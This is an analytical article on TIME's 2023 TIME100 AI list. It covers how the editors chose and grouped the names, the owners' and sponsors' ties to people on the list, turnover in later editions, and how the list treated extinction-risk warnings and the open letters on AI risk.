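# The 2023 TIME100 AI list: who was named and how TIME explained its choices

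## How TIME chose the list and explained it

The TIME100 AI is a list of the 100 people whom the editors of TIME, the American news magazine, consider the most influential in artificial intelligence. The first edition went online on 7 September 2023 and appeared in the print issue of 9 October. It has 97 entries because three of them cover two people each. TIME sorted the entries into Leaders, Innovators, Shapers and Thinkers. TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2026* (2026) uses the same four categories.

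The format of the TIME100 AI list dates to 1999, when TIME published its first list of 100 influential people. That general list has been annual since 2004. TIME added TIME100 Next, for rising figures, in 2019 and TIME100 Companies in 2021. Most people treat a place on the general list as an honour, although TIME maintains that the list recognises people for changing the world, whatever the consequences. Earlier editors also tried to distinguish influence from power. Richard Stengel, the managing editor in 2007, described influence as more a matter of ideas and example than of force, and his successor Nancy Gibbs made much the same distinction in 2014.

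### What the words meant in 2023

OpenAI, a company in San Francisco, released ChatGPT in November 2022, ten months before the list came out. ChatGPT is a chatbot that writes replies to the questions and instructions users type. It runs on a large language model, which learns patterns from very large amounts of text and uses them to predict what comes next. Programs that use learned patterns to produce text, images, video or other content are called generative AI. TIME's *The AI Arms Race Is Changing Everything* (Chow and Perrigo, 2023) reported that ChatGPT answered almost any query coherently but not always accurately, and that it had 100 million monthly users by January. Instagram took two and a half years to reach that number, according to the letter introducing that year's Companies list (TIME, 2023).

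At the time, "AI lab" meant a company or company division that built the most capable models, such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind. In its print entry on Dario and Daniela Amodei, the siblings who run Anthropic, TIME (2023) counted their company among the world's leading AI labs. TIME also explained "alignment" in the entry as insider language for keeping AI systems in line with human values. Researchers often use the term more narrowly, to mean getting a system to do what its makers or users intend.

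People used "AI risk" more loosely, to mean several different things. For a company buying software, it could mean that ChatGPT sometimes made things up or that OpenAI could train new models on whatever employees typed in, two examples TIME gave in its profile of Clara Shih, who ran the AI division of the business-software company Salesforce. In TIME's *The AI Détente* (2023), the political scientist Ian Bremmer worried about armies of convincing bots and the Chinese state's use of facial recognition. Other critics pointed to present harms such as biased decisions, badly paid data work and the unlicensed use of artists' work. Some people meant extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI kills all or nearly all of humanity. Hundreds of scientists and executives had listed this risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war in the Statement on AI Risk of 30 May 2023. Warnings about AI from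 that year, including those from TIME's own people, are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these risks the speaker meant.

### From recommendations to a hundred names

Sam Jacobs, TIME's editor-in-chief, described the selection in *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI* (2023), an essay published online with the list. The magazine's editors and reporters spent months collecting recommendations from "dozens of sources", then cut the hundreds of nominations down to 100. Naina Bajekal, the executive editor, led the effort. TIME interviewed nearly everyone on the final list, but Jacobs does not say whether it did so before or after making the final cut.

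TIME (2023) wrote in its press release that the editors had asked "industry leaders" as well as expert sources for names, a detail missing from the essay. TIME counted 43 chief executives, founders and co-founders on the list. Some of the people who suggested names therefore probably moved in the same circles as the people TIME chose, and a few may have been on the list themselves. Because TIME did not identify its sources, outsiders cannot check whether any of them suggested a colleague, an investor or themselves.

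TIME's writers then produced the entries, some as profiles and some as interviews. For the general TIME100, by contrast, the magazine has asked celebrities to write tributes to one another; in 2019 Beyoncé wrote about Michelle Obama. The AI entries are closer to ordinary reporting. When Richard Socher, founder of the search engine You.com, accused Google of copying his product's features, TIME asked Google for comment and told readers it had received none. The bylines in TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2023* (2023) suggest that a few people did much of the work. Chow wrote 15 of the 47 entries under Leaders and Innovators, with subjects ranging from the investor Marc Andreessen to the musician Grimes.

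Jacobs did not publish criteria, weights, the names of the people TIME consulted, or the longer list of nominees. TIME had disclosed somewhat more in June, when it wrote that its editors judged companies on factors including impact, innovation, ambition and success. Those terms are vague and were also unweighted, but a reader can at least argue that a given company fails on one of them. For the AI list, the only stated standard is "influential", which Jacobs does not define. He mentions the youngest and oldest people on it: Sneha Revanur, 18, who founded a youth campaign for ethical AI, and Geoffrey Hinton, 76, who helped to invent the technology and left Google that spring to speak about its dangers. Both may well belong on the list, but no published criterion covers them both or explains why someone else was left out.

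Matthew Mayo, editor-in-chief of a data-science site, wrote in KDnuggets' *Time 100 AI* on 8 September that discussion on Twitter kept returning to two people missing from the list: Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, and Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. Mayo would have added and removed names himself, and he would not endorse the list as authoritative, but he reprinted Jacobs's account of the method without disputing it. He proposed reading the list as a snapshot of how a popular magazine presents AI to a mass audience, which is the safer reading given how little TIME disclosed about its reasons.

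### What the list was for

Jacobs starts from the idea that people are behind every advance in AI, including the often invisible workers who make language models safer to use and the people who decide when and how to use them. He likens the hundred to "a map of the relationships and power centers" behind the technology. The comparison leaves room for both good and bad, and Jacobs refers to the flaws of the people on the list as well as their insights. He also emphasizes power, which Stengel and Gibbs had tried to play down. He calls Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, "perhaps the most powerful person in AI today".

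Much of the essay recounts TIME's own coverage of AI. Generative AI reached the cover in February, with a dialogue with ChatGPT, according to 80 Level's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Featured on TIME Magazine's Cover*. In March TIME ran an essay by the AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky that prompted discussion in the White House briefing room. TIME then asked on a cover whether AI could mark the end of humanity. That issue went online days after the Statement on AI Risk, which Jacobs quotes in full, noting that Altman had signed it. In a June cover story, Altman described himself as very optimistic and also ready for things to go badly wrong. For a July cover story, Perrigo travelled to the Indian state of Karnataka to meet Manu Chopra, whose start-up Karya was trying to bring some of the proceeds of the AI boom to the rural poor. Jacobs concludes from the year that the speed of AI's growth matters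 most.

The essay mentions extinction risk in its account of the year's news, but not in the passage on how TIME chose the 100 people. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a nominee's views on extinction affected the selection.

The print version of the letter is shorter. Jacobs goes straight from the February cover to the issue on the end of humanity, leaving out Yudkowsky's essay but still quoting the Statement on AI Risk in full. He also calls AI a "new technology" in print and an "explosive" one online. These look like cuts for space and shouldn't be read as a change of policy. But someone who followed the magazine's year through the print letter would have seen the extinction warning as the collective view of eminent scientists and executives, without the essay in which Yudkowsky, a lone campaigner, had made the case in TIME two months earlier.

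Bajekal explains the choices in a single sentence, which Jacobs quotes. She says TIME wanted to feature the industry leaders at the front of the AI boom, people outside their companies who were wrestling with ethical questions, and innovators around the world using AI on social problems. She does not mention extinction, though it could fall under "profound ethical questions". Her division places the ethical questions outside the companies, which is odd for a list that includes the Amodeis, who present Anthropic as a safer kind of lab. It also has no obvious place for government officials, though TIME gave them a good deal of room among the Shapers.

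Jessica Sibley, TIME's chief executive, spoke in the press release of a mission to highlight people and ideas that make the world better and "more equitable". She said the list recognised individuals leading AI innovation, including those who promote equity in AI, but she did not mention any dangers. In October, TIME reported that she told guests at a dinner for women in AI: "We looked at the dangers, the perils, but also the power and the progress." She did not specify which dangers. Her main point that evening was that TIME had looked beyond Altman, Elon Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman to designers, regulators and researchers.

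Of the three, only Jacobs mentions extinction. The larger disagreement is over whether a place on the list is a compliment. If the list is a map, it has to include people whose influence the editors may regret, but if it celebrates those who make the world more equitable, the editors need to defend including them. People of Color in Tech (2023) reported on 12 September that Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on the harms of AI and herself on the list, had written on Twitter that she was alongside "some of the worst people" and added, "May their influence wane." Her remark is a strong objection to Sibley's version but hardly one to Jacobs's, because it accepts that these people are influential.

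### The owners and the event partners

Marc Benioff, co-founder and chief executive of Salesforce, acquired TIME in 2018, according to the Improve the News Foundation. He and Lynne Benioff own and co-chair the magazine. In parentheses near the end of his essay, Jacobs says that the couple have invested in AI start-ups, that Salesforce has invested in AI companies, and that TIME has disclosed these investments "where relevant".

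The individual entries support his account. In Socher's profile, TIME names both Benioffs as investors in You.com. In the profile of Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian company Cohere, TIME mentions that Salesforce is a backer and that TIME's co-owner runs Salesforce. Shih had a more direct connection because she worked for Benioff, and TIME mentions his ownership of the magazine in her profile. TIME also says there that Salesforce invested in Anthropic and in Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three people from Anthropic and at least two from Hugging Face were on the list. Including Shih, Socher and Gomez, at least eight of the 100 worked for Salesforce or for a company in which it or the Benioffs had a stake.

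None of this is evidence that the Benioffs picked anyone. Anthropic would have been on almost any such list in 2023, and Gomez had co-authored the 2017 paper behind the design of modern language models. The Cohere entry discloses the connection, so readers can allow for it, but that doesn't show whether the connection helped anyone onto the list. To judge that, outsiders would need to know who nominated Shih and Socher, which comparable executives TIME turned down, and whether anyone at the magazine recused themselves from decisions that involved the owners' money. A published longlist and criteria would have given them a start. The secrecy of the method and the conflict of interest would each be tolerable alone, but they are harder to excuse together.

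Besides the investments Jacobs mentions in parentheses, TIME had other commercial ties to companies with staff on the list. On the day the list appeared, TIME announced several events to follow it: talks at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference, from 12 to 14 September; a dinner in October with Meta as "presenting partner"; and a talk on accessible and responsible AI in November, presented by Intel. The list included Shih from Salesforce; Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist; and Sandra Rivera, general manager of Intel's data-centre and AI group. IEEE Computer Society's *IEEE CS Authors, Speakers, and Leaders Named to Inaugural TIME100* (2023) confirms LeCun's place. TIME highlighted Rivera in the same press release that announced Intel's event.

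The list's closest connection to Salesforce was through Dreamforce, the company's conference. Salesforce's *Announcing Dreamforce* (2023) names fifteen AI speakers, at least nine of whom were on TIME's list, including Altman, Dario Amodei, Gomez and Socher. Salesforce and TIME may have sought out the same prominent people independently. But Salesforce also promised that TIME would "recognize AI innovators and leaders" at the conference, which ties the magazine's judgement rather closely to its owner's marketing. On 13 September, six days after publishing the list, Jacobs took part in a session there on how AI can make life better. Salesforce's *Beyond the Hype* (2023) lists him alongside Socher and the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li, both of whom were on the list.

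The Meta dinner took place on 12 October in San Francisco, with more than 60 guests. TIME's *Celebrating top women working on artificial intelligence* (2023) shows a Meta vice-president, Campbell Brown, posing for the group photograph beside Sibley and several women from the list. Six days later TIME and Meta held a breakfast in New York on how marketing executives can use AI. TIME advertised all these partnerships. Sibley's talk of equity also fits the events, which TIME built around women in AI and a "more inclusive future", better than it fits a list that includes Musk and Andreessen.

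TIME kept disclosing its ties to the industry as they grew. A year later, it still noted Salesforce's stake in Anthropic beneath its entry on Dario Amodei, and in its 2024 essay it counted itself among the media companies partnering with leading AI companies. The State of AI (2026) reported that by 2026 the list had a premier sponsor, the consulting firm Deloitte. The announced speakers at that year's dinner included the head of Deloitte's consulting business.

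## The hundred people and the four categories

The hundred people divide into 25 Leaders, 23 Innovators, 27 Shapers and 25 Thinkers. Some share an entry, including Dario and Daniela Amodei among the Leaders; Romesh and Sunil Wadhwani, brothers who founded the Indian research institute Wadhwani AI, among the Shapers; and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, a professor and a doctoral candidate at Princeton, among the Thinkers. The Daily Tribune, a Philippine newspaper, reprinted all four categories but left out Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, so readers who count from a copy of the list may get a different total.

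| Category | Entries | People | Women and nonbinary people | Staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | 24 | 25 | 6 | 6 |
| Innovators | 23 | 23 | 11 | 0 |
| Shapers | 26 | 27 | 14 | 2 |
| Thinkers | 24 | 25 | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 97 | 100 | 41 | 13 |

### Who went where

The 25 Leaders were executives and investors. Most ran a company or part of one, including Altman at OpenAI, Robin Li at the Chinese search company Baidu, and Alex Karp at Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and armies. Four were investors: Hoffman, Andreessen, Daniel Gross and Kai-Fu Lee, who runs Sinovation Ventures in Beijing. Only about a third had founded AI labs, and TIME listed none with a university post, although The State of AI, comparing the 2023 and 2026 lists, described the 2023 Leaders as "mostly lab founders and academics".

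The Innovators are harder to describe. Nine were artists, writers, musicians or filmmakers, and twelve were founders or executives, mostly of start-ups. The other two worked in medicine: Ziad Obermeyer, a professor at Berkeley, and Keith Dreyer of the hospital group Mass General Brigham. The label fits Rootport, an anonymous manga author who used the image generator Midjourney to make what TIME called the first completely AI-illustrated Japanese comic. It fits less well for the science fiction writer Ted Chiang or for Charlie Brooker, who created the television series *Black Mirror*. Both are known for imagining what technology does to people, and neither had built anything with AI that would explain the label.

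Seven of the Shapers held government posts. Anna Eshoo and Ted Lieu sat in the US Congress, Margrethe Vestager was at the European Commission, and Audrey Tang and Omar Al Olama were ministers in Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. Ian Hogarth chaired the British government's AI taskforce, and Elham Tabassi worked at NIST, the American standards agency. Many of the others were campaigners, such as Revanur. TIME also included three people from the industry: Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy; James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google; and Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs, whose job was to persuade officials like those in this category.

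Of the 25 people in the "Thinkers" category, eight were listed with university posts and another eight worked for companies. Most of the remaining nine led or belonged to research institutes and non-profit groups, although some of them, such as the physicist Max Tegmark, also taught at universities.

TIME mostly sorted people by job. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, but Brockman, its president, is a Leader and Sutskever, its chief scientist, is a Thinker. DeepMind co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg are split the same way, with Hassabis a Leader and Legg a Thinker. But the editors did not sort strictly. Jaime Teevan, chief scientist at Microsoft, is a Leader, while Sutskever and LeCun, who had almost the same title at other companies, are Thinkers. Noam Shazeer was one of Gomez's co-authors on the 2017 paper, and both later ran start-ups that built language models,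 but TIME made Gomez a Leader and Shazeer an Innovator. Tegmark and Dan Hendrycks each ran a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, yet Tegmark is a Thinker and Hendrycks a Shaper.

The categories are therefore not camps, and they can't be used to estimate how many people on the list held a given view. They became even looser the next year, when TIME (2024) put Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, among the Innovators and moved Mustafa Suleyman there from the Leaders.

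### Employers, gender, age and country

Going by the positions TIME printed, Google had six people on the list, more than any other company. Five worked at Google DeepMind, and Manyika worked elsewhere in Google. OpenAI had five people, Anthropic and Microsoft had three each, and Meta had one. These five companies employed 18 of the hundred, and none of the 18 is in the Innovators category.

A count of current employers also leaves out earlier jobs. Hinton, Gebru, Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, had all worked at Google. Suleyman, who ran the start-up Inflection AI in 2023, had co-founded DeepMind. The count of six greatly understates Google's importance in these people's careers, and some of the company's best-known critics used to work there.

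TIME's count of 43 chief executives, founders and co-founders almost certainly includes people from outside business, though the Daily Tribune reported it as "43 corporate leaders and founders". One of those titles appears beside 45 names on the list, and roughly a third of those people had founded or ran charities, campaign groups or research institutes, including Revanur, Gebru and Tegmark. The count also leaves out senior employees and some investors. Adding them and removing that third gives about 48 people who worked in business, just under half the list.

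TIME also said in its press release that the list included 41 women and nonbinary people. They made up just over half of the Shapers but only six of the 25 Leaders: Daniela Amodei, Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, Raquel Urtasun, Rivera, Teevan and Shih. Of these six, only Urtasun, who founded the Canadian self-driving truck company Waabi, is listed as chief executive of an independent company. The overall total is high for the technology industry, but the Leaders category suggests that women and nonbinary people were much less well represented among those running AI companies in 2023.

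TIME got the age range of 18 to 76 wrong. Hinton's published birth date is 6 December 1947, so he was 75 when the list came out. He wasn't the oldest person on it, either. Eshoo, born on 13 December 1942, was 80. These are small errors, but TIME put the range in both the editor's essay and the press release.

TIME published no totals by country, and the job titles it printed often don't name a country. Roughly two-thirds of the hundred worked in the United States or for American organisations. Britain was a distant second, largely because DeepMind is in London. Canada had Hinton, Urtasun, Gomez and the Montreal researcher Yoshua Bengio. China had three people: Robin Li, Kai-Fu Lee and Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

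Africa had four people on the list, one more than China. Pelonomi Moiloa ran the start-up Lelapa AI in South Africa, and Linda Dounia Rebeiz made art in Senegal. In Kenya, Kate Kallot ran Amini and Richard Mathenge organised content moderators. Bajekal's stated wish to feature people around the world who were using AI on social problems helps make sense of these proportions, which would be hard to defend as a measure of power over AI in 2023.

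### Who was missing

The 2023 list did not include the chief executives of Microsoft, Google or Meta. TIME named Teevan from Microsoft, along with the company's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and Kalika Bali, one of its researchers in India. It named Manyika and the DeepMind staff from Google, LeCun from Meta, and nobody from Amazon or Apple.

A year later Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta were all Leaders. In the essay accompanying that list, TIME (2024) wrote that start-up labs had dominated AI in 2023 and that a few technology giants had since shown outsize influence. That explains some of the change, but by the first list Pichai had already run Google for eight years and Microsoft was already OpenAI's main backer. The editors may have preferred people who worked on AI full time, though Musk, who was also running Tesla and SpaceX, would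 be an exception.

No Chinese official appeared either, although TIME included officials from the United States, Britain, the European Union, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. Zeng worked for a state academy, but as a researcher. The omission is hard to justify on grounds of influence, because China's rules for public generative AI services had taken effect on 15 August, three weeks before the list came out. In 2024 TIME included Zhuang Rongwen, head of the Cyberspace Administration of China, which led the drafting of those rules. It classed him as a Leader, whereas all the officials on the 2023 list had been Shapers.

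Karpathy, one of the two absentees Mayo had noted on Twitter, joined the Thinkers in the same year. So the second edition filled several of the most obvious gaps in the first. Because the list is annual, a famous person's absence from one edition may mean only that TIME expected to include him later. Other gaps look more like accidents of where the reporters had been looking. For example, TIME picked Rootport for a comic made with Midjourney but picked nobody from Midjourney.

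### Turnover since 2023

Ninety-one of the people on the 2024 list had not been on the 2023 list. TIME took this as a sign of how quickly the field was changing. But it also wrote that its editors had consulted members of the 2023 list to find "the best new additions to our community", and editors looking for new people would find them even if the field were not changing. For the fourth edition, Jacobs (2026) used the same language in *How We Chose the 2026 TIME100 AI*, again promising readers the best new additions.

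For the third edition, TIME (2025) reported that only 16 of the hundred had appeared before, and again linked the figure to rapid change in the industry. The number of returning people rose from nine in 2024, but the pool of earlier names also grew, from 100 to 191, because anyone on either previous list counted. The share of the pool that returned was therefore similar, at 9 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025. TIME named 275 different people across the three editions.

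Some of the people TIME dropped had clearly not lost their influence. TIME left Elon Musk out in 2024, and TweakTown's gaming editor objected in *TIME's most 100 influential people in AI list doesn't include Elon Musk* that the actress Scarlett Johansson had made the list and Musk had not. Musk was back in 2025 and 2026.

Huang was on the first three lists but not the fourth. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang and Lisa Su snubbed by TIME's 2026 list* (2026) called the omission inexplicable. It is strange, since TIME had made "The Architects of AI" its Person of the Year the previous December and counted Huang among them. Вильтовский (2026), in *Time назвал 100 самых влиятельных людей в сфере ИИ*, a news item on the Russian site Lifehacker, wrote that the emphasis had moved from suppliers of computing power to developers of applications. The rest of the list contradicts this, since it includes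 the heads of the chipmakers Broadcom and Micron and of the data-centre operators CoreWeave and Nscale.

At least ten of the original hundred were on the 2026 list, compared with nine on the 2024 list. TIME named Altman, Brockman, Musk, both Amodeis and Ibrahim as Leaders. Вильтовский mentions Clark and Sutskever, The State of AI discusses LeCun's profile, and Fei-Fei Li was on the cover. If places on the list tracked influence and the original hundred were steadily losing it, fewer of them should have appeared in 2026 than in 2024.

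At least five of the ten must have left the list and returned. Nine people stayed on in 2024, and six of them were Altman, Huang, Hassabis, Suleyman, Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had been working on alignment at OpenAI. That leaves only three places for the other eight people known to have been on the 2026 list. Some people kept their places after changing jobs. By September 2024 Leike had gone to Anthropic, Suleyman to Microsoft, and Sutskever to a new company of his own.

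By contrast, none of the 23 Innovators from 2023 appeared among the Leaders or Innovators of 2024 or 2026. Some of their start-ups may have faded, but the simpler explanation is that TIME uses the category to feature new people each year. It has only a few heads of leading AI labs to choose from, but many artists and founders doing something interesting with AI.

Changes in the list's overall make-up are probably better evidence than changes in which individuals appear. 凤凰网's *吴泳铭、李飞飞登《时代》百大AI人物封面，华为何庭波共11位华人上榜* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, counted 11 people of Chinese descent on the 2026 list, down from 13 in 2025. The count omits some Chinese Americans, so it measures ancestry poorly, but ten of the 11 worked for companies or laboratories founded in China, compared with three people in 2023. According to The Express Tribune's *TIME names 100 most influential people in AI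 for 2026* (2026), Jacobs pointed to Yang Zhilin of the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, whose models have occasionally outperformed advanced American ones.

Hardware companies' presence on the list grew similarly. Huang and Rivera were the only people from chip companies among the Leaders of 2023. The State of AI picked out nine people from chip, cloud and data-centre companies in 2026, although it wrongly placed two of them among the Leaders. Editors' interests can also shift, and TIME may only have noticed in 2026 what was already true in 2023. Chinese companies and chipmakers mattered a good deal to AI when the first list appeared, and a reader who relied on it would have underestimated both.

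## How the list treated warnings of human extinction

Jacobs did not explain whether a nominee's views on extinction counted for or against them. The jobs of the people TIME chose, the open letters they had signed and their TIME profiles give different impressions of how much attention the subject got. Only six of the hundred worked at organisations or on teams concerned with catastrophic risk from AI, but at least 25 had signed the Statement on AI Risk.

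### Six jobs, or eight

TIME listed Yudkowsky, Hendrycks and Jess Whittlestone as Shapers. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Hendrycks ran the Center for AI Safety, the San Francisco non-profit that published the Statement, and Whittlestone was head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Tegmark, Leike and Paul Christiano were Thinkers. Tegmark led the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, and Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center. Leike, the only one of the six at an AI lab, co-led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which looked for ways to control AI systems much more capable than people.

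TIME listed none of them as Leaders because it sorted people by job, not because it ranked them low. But anyone who read only that category would have encountered extinction risk, if at all, through people who were building or funding the technology.

The count of six depends on how one classifies people such as Russell and Ian Hogarth. Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, which works on keeping AI under human control, but TIME listed him as a professor. Hogarth is harder to classify. He was an investor and co-wrote a yearly survey of the field when he signed the pause letter and then the Statement. In June 2023, within weeks of his signing the Statement, the British government put him in charge of a new team to study the safety of the most capable AI models. No one else on the list who had warned about advanced AI had moved as quickly from signing letters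 to holding public office. The Daily Tribune reports that TIME listed him as chair of the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce, the team's name by September. In November the government turned it into the AI Safety Institute.

Russell and Hogarth bring the total to eight. The count excludes Hinton and Bengio, probably the two most eminent scientists to have warned of extinction, because neither had a job specifically about that risk. It shows how many specialists TIME included, but very little about what the others on the list believed.

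### Who signed the Statement

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence that calls for making the prevention of human extinction by AI "a global priority", together with dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed it when it came out (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*), and more than 500 had signed by the time TIME profiled Hendrycks.

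At least 25 of the 100 people on TIME's list are among the published names. Seven were Leaders: Altman, Dario and Daniela Amodei, Hassabis, Ibrahim, Scott and Suleyman. The musician Grimes was the only Innovator. The eight Shapers were Hogarth, Tang, Manyika, Lieu, Yudkowsky, Hendrycks, Whittlestone and Tristan Harris, who ran the Center for Humane Technology. The nine Thinkers were Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Legg, Sutskever, Leike, Christiano, Tegmark and Zeng.

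| Category | People | Jobs concerned with catastrophic AI risk | Signed the Statement (at least) | Signed the pause letter (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | 25 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| Innovators | 23 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapers | 27 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Thinkers | 25 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 6 | 25 | 6 |

The web page for the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* already listed twenty-four of these names the day after the statement's release. Lieu's appears only in a later copy of the page. TIME's editors could therefore have known about almost all of the signatures when they chose the list.

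Signatories made up a quarter of the list, which is a lot, but this doesn't show that TIME favoured people who feared extinction. TIME and the Center for AI Safety had both looked for prominent people in AI. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names fifteen notable signatories, seven of whom were on TIME's list three months later. To detect a preference, one would need to know how many of the nominees TIME rejected had signed.

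Of the 13 people on the list from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, eight had signed the warning, compared with 17 of the other 87. People at the three labs were therefore about three times as likely as the rest to have signed. Perhaps those closest to the technology were the most worried, or perhaps the Center tried hardest to recruit them. The Center did advertise the signatures of the lab chiefs, and it pointed out that no leaders from Meta had signed. LeCun, the only person from Meta on TIME's list, is not among the signatories.

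Signing also committed people to very little, because the sentence contains no probability, date or remedy. Someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a hundred could sign it in good faith next to Yudkowsky, who thought extinction almost certain. The Center intended this, and wrote on the same page that the short text was meant to make severe risks easier to talk about and to show how many experts took them seriously. But in the headline of its press release, it described the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War", which is a claim about the size of the danger, when the signatories had agreed only about its priority.

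### Who signed the pause letter

The pause letter was far more demanding. In the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop on their own. Labs and independent experts were to use the pause to write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check that developers followed them. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that the letter did not call for halting all AI research or withdrawing products already on the market.

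The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter. Its signatories asked whether people should risk losing control of civilisation to machines that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", but they also asked about propaganda and the loss of jobs, so somebody worried only about jobs could have signed. A signature is therefore poor evidence that someone believed AI might cause extinction. It is better evidence that they were willing to support a halt that would have delayed the labs' work and cost them money.

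At least six of TIME's hundred did support it: Bengio, Russell, Musk, Tegmark, Harris and Hogarth. Their names appear in Career Settler's *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), an anonymous blog's copy of the first 1,341 entries, some of them duplicates. Kahn (2023) reported in Fortune that over 1,100 people had signed by 29 March, and the total eventually reached 31,810, so more of TIME's hundred may have signed. Kahn also confirms Musk's signature, Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* confirms Bengio's, and TIME mentioned Russell's in his profile. Tegmark was president of the institute that published the letter. For Harris and Hogarth the blog is the only evidence here, though both also signed the Statement.

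Of the six, only Musk did not sign the Statement. At least 26 people on TIME's list had therefore signed one document or the other, and at least five had signed both. None of the eight Statement signatories from the three labs is among the early names on the pause letter. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) reported that Altman had criticised the pause letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause", and observed that the 22-word Statement hardly had more. The Statement was easier for a company like OpenAI to support because it did not ask the company to stop any of its work.

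Not signing the letter didn't necessarily mean opposing a pause, however. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he wanted a complete and indefinite shutdown and thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He explained this in his essay for TIME that March, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. Altman didn't sign because he did not accept the letter's case for a pause.

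### What TIME wrote about four people who gave warnings

Unlike a signature, a profile can explain why someone is worried, but TIME's entries on Hinton, Yudkowsky, Russell and Hendrycks vary a good deal in how well they do so. All four had already spoken publicly about the dangers of advanced AI, so their profiles don't show how TIME handled the subject with a chip executive or a novelist.

TIME explains Hinton's warning most clearly. He had long assumed that the brain was better than the machines he and others were building. In February 2023, TIME reported, he came to think that digital intelligence might already be better, just not yet as big. TIME's writer added that, at the current rate of growth, AI systems could have 100 trillion connections within five years, roughly as many as there are between neurons in a human brain. The comparison is rough, and it supports Hinton's fear only if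 a connection in software is about as useful as one in the brain, which is the point on which he had changed his mind. He concluded that such systems would "get smarter than us and take over", and suggested asking a chicken what that feels like. He gave no probability in the passage.

Yudkowsky gave the most extreme estimate, telling TIME that there was a 99 per cent chance of AI wiping out all of humanity. In his March essay he had called for a total halt to development, backed by international agreements under which governments could "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". TIME credited him with reaching a wide audience. He had expected no one to listen when he appeared on a cryptocurrency podcast that February, but he later gave a TED talk and was a guest on a congressman's podcast.

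But the profile contains neither his argument for the 99 per cent figure nor an objection from anyone who rejects it. TIME called him "controversial" and noted that he had attended neither high school nor college, while it introduced Hinton as one of the most influential AI researchers of the past 50 years. A reader with only these credentials to go on would probably trust Hinton more.

TIME also read too much into one piece of evidence. On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new mission was "Death With Dignity" and put humanity's chance of survival at zero. As evidence that this was not an April Fools' joke, TIME noted that MIRI does not match its employees' retirement savings. A spokesperson had explained that AI would disrupt the future so much, "for worse or for better", that ordinary retirement planning was pointless. Someone who expected AI to turn out very well could hold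 the same view.

Russell came across as the most hopeful of the four. CHAI's *100 Most Influential People in AI* (2023) quotes TIME's report that he felt more optimistic than he had a decade earlier. He thought recent advances and warnings from leading scientists, such as the pause letter, had made governments receptive to the idea that they needed to do something about safety. His optimism was about the response to AI, and is compatible with thinking the technology itself more dangerous than before. According to TIME, Yudkowsky was also a little more optimistic, because concern about AI was becoming mainstream, but he still expected everyone to die.

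### Why 80 per cent and 99 per cent are hard to compare

Hendrycks, who gave the other figure, told TIME that militaries would realise how much powerful AI mattered to national security and that, without strong international coordination, an arms race between countries would follow. He predicted an 80 per cent chance that such a race would end in a catastrophe that could kill all or most of humanity.

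Set beside Yudkowsky's 99 per cent, this looks like a slightly milder version of the same forecast. The two numbers answer different questions, though. Yudkowsky's is unconditional: it is his estimate of the chance of extinction, taking into account everything that might happen first. Hendrycks's is conditional, because it applies only if there is an arms race. To turn it into an overall estimate, one also has to know how likely he thought a race was and how likely he thought a catastrophe was without one. If *r* is the chance of a race and *x* the chance of catastrophe without one, then

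overall chance = 0.8 × *r* + *x* × (1 − *r*).

If the chance of an arms race were 50 per cent, a race would contribute 40 percentage points (0.8 × 0.5) to the overall chance of catastrophe. The total would then be between 40 per cent, if catastrophe were impossible without a race, and 90 per cent, if it were certain without one. If the chance of a race were 10 per cent, a race would contribute only 8 points. TIME gave neither the chance of a race nor the chance of catastrophe without one, so readers can't work out Hendrycks's overall estimate from the profile.

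The outcomes also differ, because Yudkowsky was talking about everyone dying, while Hendrycks included disasters that some people survive. Hendrycks gave a rough timescale, joking or half joking that within 20 years either his job would be automated or he would be dead. TIME attached no date to Yudkowsky's figure.

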